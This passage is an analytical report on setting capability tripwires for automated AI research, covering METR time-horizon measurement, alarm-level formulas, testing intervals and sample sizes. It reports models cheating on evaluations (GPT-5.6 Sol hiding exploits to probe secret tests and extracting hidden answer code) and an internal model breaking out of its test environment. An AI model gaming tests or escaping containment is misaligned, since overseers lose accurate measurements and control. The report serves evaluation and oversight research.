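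A complete research project is a more direct test of whether a model can replace researchers. But Karnofsky points out that many important research tasks might take months and need large computing budgets. The developer might have trained a successor before the judges reached a verdict.

The share of research work done by AI is much easier to track, because a company can calculate it from its own records. But the result depends heavily on what counts as AI's share. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work as of August 2026. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. On the same scale, AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90 percent. A trigger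 set at half of all research work would be far off if the rule counted only work that AI leads, but long past if it also counted work on which AI collaborates. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a value of its automation metrics that would trigger limits.

Automating a large share of the work also may not speed it up by a similar amount. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply research labour by 900, but the researchers expected that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. If experiments that cannot be sped up take half of a project's time, making everything else 900 times faster would only about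 double the overall pace.

The acceleration factor, which divides the current pace of AI progress by an earlier pace, avoids this problem by measuring the outcome directly. It also captures speed-ups that no one anticipated. Its main weakness is that testers need several models or several months of data to see a change in pace, and by then the acceleration is under way. Progress might also speed up because companies bought more chips, rather than because AI is taking over research.

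Uplift trials and simulated attacks look more like the harm, so a positive result is harder to dismiss. A good uplift trial is expensive, but it would rarely raise an alarm about a model that is no more useful to a novice than a search engine. A completed simulated attack is more ambiguous because the same skill helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Karnofsky suggests assessing a model's value to both sides before anyone deploys it widely.

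Real incidents are the most convincing evidence, but they come too late to prevent the harm they reveal. Field recounts that in July 2026 an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and compromised a third party. An incident like this can justify emergency restrictions or a lower threshold for the next model, but a tripwire's main purpose is to trigger action before one happens.

No candidate does well on every condition. Cheap measures are best for deciding when to begin expensive tests, whose results are better grounds for a pause. Incidents can be used to check both, because serious harm from a model that had set off no tripwire would show that a threshold was too high or that the indicator was the wrong one to use.

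### Two thresholds for automated AI research

At a two-day workshop, an international group of 20 experts tried to define the danger of automated AI research in more detail. They reached general agreement on the two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*.

A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has crossed the threshold if giving up its agents would reduce its software research productivity more than laying off half its researchers and engineers. The group recommended that, by then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.

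Threshold Two is the point at which agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities. It has four parts:

- The agents can reach those capabilities quickly, for example within a year.
- The capabilities are sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.
- The agents need less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training.
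- They need no more human help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give.

By this point, developers should be telling their governments promptly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. They should also have security strong enough to stop outsiders and the agents themselves from stealing critical software. A company could cross Threshold One without reaching Threshold Two if better software alone does not produce rapid gains.

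Neither threshold is ready to use as a tripwire, and the group called them "communication tools, not triggers for action". Threshold One depends on a comparison that no company will carry out, because none will lay off half its researchers to measure the loss. A company could withdraw its agents from some teams for a few weeks and measure how much those teams slowed down, but it would still have to estimate the effect of losing half its researchers.

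The suggested indicators for Threshold One include the volume of code agents write, the length of the tasks they can do, and the opinions of technical staff. Code volume has already proved a poor guide. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines as they would without AI tools, but Field notes that the company doubts they are eight times as productive.

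Threshold Two is harder still to observe, because it concerns what agents could achieve over the following year. The group proposed no specific metric, but suggested tracking the pace of algorithmic progress, running controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and watching how quickly scores rise on tests of dangerous capabilities. They estimated that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a warning that came only when a company reached either threshold would be far too late.

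Bodkin and colleagues propose a trigger based on whether people understand their own research, which avoids the need to measure automation. An independent auditor would choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but not why the resulting model acts as it does, which nobody in the industry can fully explain. If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they could show they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

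An outside audit is a promising way to enforce the recommendation that developers understand their own systems, and it produces a definite result. But it detects a loss of human oversight, not a dangerous capability. Researchers who understood every detail of their work could still build a model that helps people make weapons, so audits would have to be used alongside capability tripwires.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

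Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether such thresholds could work. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of those interviewed worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

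Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, although Bodkin and colleagues count, from the study's chart, only 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk. Many feared that it would amplify every other risk and outpace institutions' ability to respond.

The interviewees split over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. One current company researcher thought verification would be extremely difficult, and another expected any threshold fixed now to look silly later. A former company researcher wanted rules that could adapt as capabilities changed, while a nonprofit researcher preferred mandatory reporting. Another former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

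Researchers' affiliation mattered more to their views on how clear the path to automated AI research is. Those at frontier companies mostly thought they could get there through steady improvement, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. Company researchers have watched progress up close, but they also chose to join these companies, which gain from high expectations. Academics told the interviewers that scepticism is part of their professional culture and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation.

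These results describe a range of arguments better than they measure opinion. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through personal networks or referrals. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the transcripts, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place a year before the latest figures on automation at Anthropic.

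Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. But a government that receives reports still has to decide how to respond, and setting a threshold lets it make part of that decision before a company has a finished model to defend. Field's later recommendations partly combine the two approaches. He proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run its own time-horizon benchmark and publish regular forecasts, so that Congress does not have to rely on companies or nonprofits.

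### Precision and relevance

Participant 24, a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit, described the most serious difficulty: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. A vague line such as "no autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear well but is hard to test, while an exact score might have little to do with an intelligence explosion.

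The dilemma is much weaker for uplift to novices, because the danger of people without expertise making a weapon is fairly concrete. If a trial shows that 12 percent of novices can complete comparable laboratory work with a model's help and almost none can without it, the result is precise and closely related to the harm. The trial still differs from the real danger, because it uses a harmless substitute and participants do not have to obtain restricted materials. But making the threshold more precise, for instance by changing "substantial chance" to 10 percent, does not increase that difference.

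Time horizons are a worse trigger because a model might complete a 40-hour programming task and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Participant 24 distinguished choosing experiments from carrying them out, and 15 participants drew some version of this distinction. One participant from a frontier company suggested watching for a 40-hour horizon, which he guessed was about five doublings away in 2025. If each doubling took four months, as he assumed, models would reach it in 20 months. Developers could plan around such a clear threshold, but it would trip too early if choosing experiments is the real obstacle.

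A tripwire set at 40 hours of autonomous work could also trip too late. A company might run thousands of copies of a model on shorter tasks and have its own researchers combine the results. Research could then speed up considerably before any single copy could work alone for that long.

Several other milestones from the interviews have already turned out to be weaker signals than they seemed. By August 2026, Field counted top performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and early systems that run their own experiments among the milestones AI had passed. These were precise, checkable events, but people still supervise AI research.

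The dilemma is therefore real for AI research, but it is more serious for the danger level than for the alarm level. An alarm only has to detect something that would very probably come before an intelligence explosion, and a false alarm does less harm if the initial response is a round of harder tests rather than an immediate halt. Full automation of AI research would almost certainly require models that can work for long periods without help, so a long time horizon is a good reason to start those tests. A short time horizon is reassuring only if the tasks used to measure it include choosing experiments as well as programming, and if the company is not already getting large gains from many copies working on shorter tasks.

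## Measuring autonomous completion of long research tasks

The time horizon is the best-developed indicator of whether a model could take over the work of AI researchers. But the capability of concern, "reliable autonomous completion of long-horizon research tasks", is loosely defined, and two testers who interpret it differently can get results for the same model that differ by a factor of ten or more.

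### What the words have to mean

"Long-horizon" refers to how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model works on it. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The task must also be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a developer could split them among a thousand copies of the model. A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR times people who are new to a project, so someone who already knew the code would often finish METR's two-hour tasks sooner.

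The tripwire has to define "reliable" as a specific success rate. Testers can measure a 50 percent rate most easily, but METR (2026), in a note by one of the method's main authors, points out that some work isn't worth automating below 98 percent. The right level depends partly on how easily a company can recognise a good result. If checking is easy, the company can run the model five times and keep the best attempt. Five attempts at 50 percent would produce at least one success 97 percent of the time if they were independent, but in practice they aren't. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts on the mixed tasks, five tries would raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to only about 66 percent. An 80 percent rate is a sensible compromise,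 and METR already publishes time horizons for it.

A model completes a task autonomously if people do no more than write the brief, supply the computers and data, and judge the finished work. They may not give hints, make corrections or take decisions while the model is working. METR's test runs meet this standard, but long projects usually involve feedback from managers and colleagues, and METR has no tasks in which the model and a person work back and forth. Its note therefore leaves open whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with ordinary supervision.

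Evaluators also have to decide when a task is complete. METR mostly relies on automatic scoring, but in follow-up work it found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their output as a whole. For research, a better standard is whether an expert in the field would accept the result without substantial corrections.

"Research" is the hardest word to define. Chan and colleagues divide AI research and development into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. They note that benchmarks mainly cover software engineering. Writing a training script to someone else's specification is engineering, even if it takes a week. A research task should require the model to make some of the important choices, such as which hypothesis to test or how to interpret a surprising result.

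If the project length were set at 40 hours, for example, a model would have the capability if it succeeded on at least 80 percent of coherent projects that take a skilled newcomer that long. It would have to work from a written brief alone, choose at least some of the experiments, and produce results that experts accept. METR's time horizon covers success on projects of a given length much better than it covers whether experts would accept the results.

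### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. METR has since enlarged the set of tasks, but the method is much the same.

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check.

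To assign each task a length, METR then hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. For tasks that nobody attempted or finished, a researcher estimates the length. Both methods are noisy. In a March review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80 percent of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates within a factor of four.

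Next, testers connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. They adjust the scaffold on a few practice tasks, then run the model six times on each test task, with limits on time and output. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or reached one of these limits. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. The predicted success rate on a task of length *t* is

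success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the rate is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The horizon at any other success rate *p* follows from the same two numbers:

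horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve to each.

### Reading the curve at higher reliability

METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter, or 3.4 doublings, which gives *b* a value of about 0.58. With both parameters known, the formula gives the horizon at any reliability, as well as the 50 percent horizon that a model with the same slope would need to complete 40-hour tasks at that reliability.

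| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon needed for 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 27 minutes | About 430 hours |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | About 1,700 hours |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | About 100,000 hours |

The choice between 50 and 80 percent therefore greatly affects when a tripwire triggers. A gap of 3.4 doublings takes about 14 months to close if horizons double every four months, and two years if they double every seven. A company and a regulator that agreed on a threshold of 40 hours but assumed different success rates could disagree by that much about when to act.

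The seven-second horizon in the bottom row comes from extrapolating a two-parameter curve far beyond what the data can support, so it is not a finding about the model. It would be strange if a system that often completes five-hour programming tasks could be trusted only with seven-second ones. METR explains in its note on limitations that nobody can fit a 99 percent horizon without a much larger and cleaner task suite, with roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each length band. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

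Even the 80 percent horizon depends on results at other difficulty levels. Because the whole curve has one slope, improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80 percent horizon. Failures on easy tasks also distort the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, METR tried changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The change also reduced the 50 percent horizon needed for 80 percent reliability at 40 hours from about 410 hours to less than 180.

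A tripwire should therefore use the success rate that testers observe on tasks near the threshold length. A rule that triggers at 80 percent success on 40-hour tasks would need a good number of tasks of about that length, rather than a curve fitted mostly to shorter ones.

Extrapolating over time has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed probably required less improvement than the multiples suggest. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm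 of task length, so the finding doesn't imply that growth will now stall.

### The latest values and the top of the suite

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
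| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's January announcement of the enlarged suite (METR, 2026), so the value for Opus 4.5 is higher here than in the original estimate. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figures for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

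The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In the January data, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends on the tasks. With the old task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the trend across the same models look steeper.

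The suite has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. According to Metavert, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and METR says none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and METR has warned on its tracker since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite could not support a 40-hour tripwire because it has no tasks of that length.

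A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced nearly all of the drop to a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the drop probably reflects how few long tasks there are.

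METR released a new set of results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. The longer tasks address the suite's most obvious gap, but their lengths are estimates, so there are probably still too few human timings for the longest tasks.

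### How to score a model that cheats

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exposed a different weakness by cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

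| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If the tripwire were set at 40 hours at 50 percent reliability, the same test runs would put the model well below it under the usual rule and above it under either alternative. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but a tripwire is supposed to make this kind of judgment unnecessary.

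None of the simple rules for scoring cheating attempts is good enough. Stealing an answer doesn't show that a model can do research, so a cheating attempt should not count as a success. But counting every such attempt as a failure could make a dangerous model look weak, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts removes the results testers most need, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left no data on several informative long tasks.

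A tripwire should instead set a maximum cheating rate in advance and treat any result above it as inconclusive. The testers would then have to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, which would give testers some control over the problem. If they couldn't get a clean result by an agreed date, the developer should respond as if the model had reached the alarm level. Otherwise, a developer could benefit when its model's cheating makes the test inconclusive.

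### Tests closer to real research

RE-Bench, which supplies five of METR's tasks, was an early attempt to test AI research directly. In each task, a model tries to improve something measurable in machine learning, such as a program's speed or the quality of a small model. The tasks no longer distinguish well between the best models. On one that involved training a small chat model with reinforcement learning, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Opus 4.6 also succeeded every time on two others and 86 percent of the time on a fourth. These tasks accounted for most of its lead on the public part of the suite.

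PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers. This work is longer and messier than fixing a program, but researchers have already chosen the question and found an answer. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can recognise an idea worth pursuing.

METR (2026) has begun to test more of that ability. It had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and another involved reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR said it was not checking whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

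The November update also included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. These findings are hard to reconcile unless an evaluation could pass the bar without being useful.

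### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Companies can also measure how agents perform on the work their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

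That claim is much weaker than a claim of reliable autonomy. People set the agents' tasks and could step in. Between roughly February and July, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. This may have inflated the success rates, since a result that is hard to classify may also be hard to use.

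OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four- to eight-hour tasks, still well below 80 percent in both cases.

Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. It also reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. A tripwire based only on the average success rate could miss a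 model that had become excellent at the few tasks limiting progress.

Most of the important ideas still come from people. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the core ideas in their areas for two recent models. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the agents' progress.

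### Do tidy tasks overstate research ability?

Critics of time horizons argue that success on neat, automatically scored problems is weak evidence of how well a model can do real research. Lee points out that goals at work often change partway through, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. METR's results support part of the objection, since agents did worse on its messier tasks. Training probably adds to the gap. Developers can use almost any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, so models get far more practice at the kind of problem that appears in benchmarks.

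Horizons also vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons for screen-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The trends were broadly similar, but a long horizon in programming doesn't carry over to every skill a researcher might need.

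Naam makes the strongest version of this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, and he argues that the gap is growing.

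Part of the gap arises because Naam predicts the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. The longest 80 percent horizon he shows from METR's own chart is about four hours, for Mythos Preview, or 15 times the OpenAI figure. The human task times may also reflect different levels of expertise in the two kinds of test. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist's pace, this could account for much of the difference, but it would not make the agents any better at OpenAI's actual work.

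The claim of slow progress also depends on which success rate is used. METR's formula, applied to the midpoints of OpenAI's two task lengths, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is within the range of the benchmark trends. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points is crude, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the lengths OpenAI reported. But both sides could be right, since agents may be getting better quickly at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

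The objection is weakest for research with a clear numerical goal. A company that wants a lower prediction error from the same amount of computation can let agents try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. The agents need little research taste for this, provided each experiment takes little compute. A model that is good only at well-defined problems might therefore speed up some AI research considerably, even if it could not write an acceptable paper.

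Benchmark horizons can therefore justify an alarm, but deciding whether a model has reached the danger level requires a trial on real research projects. These should be unpublished, so that the model cannot have learned the answers in training, and should come from several areas of AI research. The judges should not know whether a person or a model produced each result. Human researchers should attempt the same projects, because experts reject plenty of human work too. Without that comparison, a 40 percent acceptance rate could mean either that the model is a poor researcher or that it is about as good as the people it might replace.

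## Setting the threshold, the safety margin and the testing interval

Setting the danger level requires a judgment about harm. The alarm level can then be calculated from the danger level, the pace of progress, the testing interval and the response time.

### Deriving the alarm level

In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and the developer then needs time to respond while its models keep improving. If time horizons double at a steady pace, the response will finish in time only if

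alarm level = danger level / 2^((testing interval + response time) / doubling time)

or lower. Take a danger level of 160 hours at 80 percent reliability, which is about a month of full-time work. This figure is only an illustration. If testers check every three months and the response takes six, up to nine months can pass between the crossing and the end of the response. With horizons doubling every four months, nine months contain 2.25 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 4.8. The alarm therefore has to sound at 34 hours.

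The table repeats the calculation for other testing intervals and for the range of doubling times in METR's data and later estimates. The response time is six months in every case.

| Testing interval | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 hours | 48 hours | 30 hours |
| 3 months | 66 hours | 34 hours | 19 hours |
| 6 months | 49 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |

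Faster progress requires an earlier alarm because the same nine months contain more doublings. Moving from quarterly to half-yearly tests also lowers the required alarm level, by about a quarter at the slowest pace and by half at the fastest.

Underestimating how fast horizons grow can use up most of the safety margin. Suppose a regulator sets the alarm at 66 hours because it expects horizons to double every seven months, but they actually double every four. A model then goes from 66 hours to 160 in about five months. If three months pass before the next test, the developer has two months left for a six-month response. If horizons double every 89 days, it has about three weeks.

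The response time matters just as much. Experts at the workshop on automated AI research estimated that most safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. If the response takes 24 months, tests are quarterly and the horizon doubles every four months, the alarm level falls to about 90 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours in spring 2026, so that alarm would have sounded before then. Developers therefore have to start on the slowest safeguards without waiting for an alarm, or be ready to stop improving their models until those safeguards are finished. If a developer stopped improving its models on the day of the alarm, the margin would need to cover only the testing interval, and a 95-hour alarm would be early enough with four-month doublings.

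The formula omits two factors that lower the alarm level. Testing takes time, and allowing two weeks for it reduces the alarm level from 34 hours to 31. Testers may also underestimate the model's horizon. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, they should halve the 34-hour level to about 17 hours.

### Where the danger level comes from

Ideally, the danger level would follow from a decision about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* places that decision at the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk. Koessler and colleagues explain how a company or regulator can then turn the risk limit into a capability threshold. It builds a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

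Anterola and colleagues give a formula for the middle step in cases of deliberate misuse. Expected yearly harm is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, a success causes $10 billion of damage, and society will accept at most $1 billion a year in additional expected damage from AI. An AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than half a percentage point. The danger level is the test result that corresponds to that increase.

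The result is only as reliable as its inputs. If 200 groups made the attempt instead of 20, the permissible increase would be a twentieth of a point. Nobody can count such groups precisely, and linking a test score to success in a real attack requires another uncertain estimate. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues give risk estimates only a supporting role. They also point out that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

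Even with better data, someone must still decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limits, but so far companies have set them, and loosely. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance and noted that OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to this definition.

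The method does not yet work for automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues judge that nobody can currently model the paths to harm, because nothing like it has happened before. The 160-hour danger level is therefore a guess about when AI could take over substantial research projects, and no calculation of risk supports it.

### Intervals and margins in company frameworks

Nine of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared address how often to test. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company has since replaced, most clearly explains how the interval and the margin fit together. It defined an "alert threshold" for its early-warning tests, to flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. If progress made the buffer too small, the company could test more often or move the threshold. This approach follows the logic of the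 formula, but the framework gave no numbers, so an outsider could not tell whether the buffer was large enough.

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing interval and a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in a model's scale. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy updates page that in the first year it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict what a scaled-up model could do, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

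Rushed tests can understate a model's abilities, but models keep improving during the extra three months. By the formula, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7 in that time. The longer interval is worthwhile only if rushing would make testers underestimate the horizon by more than that.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is looser on both points. Under it, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks AI is developing too fast for that. Anthropic does accept that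 earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with milder safeguards attached, "may be sensible", and these would work as alarm levels.

Testing on a fixed schedule also misses improvements between tests. OpenAI says it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers monitor cheap benchmarks during training and order fuller tests when scores jump. Automated comparisons take days, while closer study of a model near a threshold can take a couple of weeks. Combining the two shortens the effective testing interval without rushing the fuller tests, provided the developer has published how large a jump triggers them.

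The Forum also notes that when to test depends on the danger. An amateur usually can't misuse a model until it is released, so testing shortly before release may be early enough. A model that can do AI research can pose a risk as soon as the developer uses it internally. Tests for a research tripwire should therefore be scheduled around internal use rather than public release.

### How many tasks a verdict needs

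Suppose a model attempts five long tasks and succeeds on all of them. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent would do this about 5 percent of the time, since 0.55 multiplied by itself five times is 0.05. Five successes in five therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is above about 55 percent. In general, if a model succeeds on all *n* tasks, the lowest rate consistent with the result is

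lowest rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Showing that a model's success rate is at least 80 percent takes 14 successes in 14 attempts, and showing that it is at least 99 percent takes 299 in 299. A few failures are also inconclusive, because a model that fails all five tasks could still have a true success rate of 45 percent.

Real results are usually mixed. The next table lists the scores that would be enough to determine whether a model's true success rate is above or below 80 percent.

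| Tasks | Shows a rate above 80% | Shows a rate below 80% | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No score | 0 or 1 | 2 to 5 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 to 8 | 9 to 13 |
| 60 | 54 to 60 | 0 to 42 | 43 to 53 |

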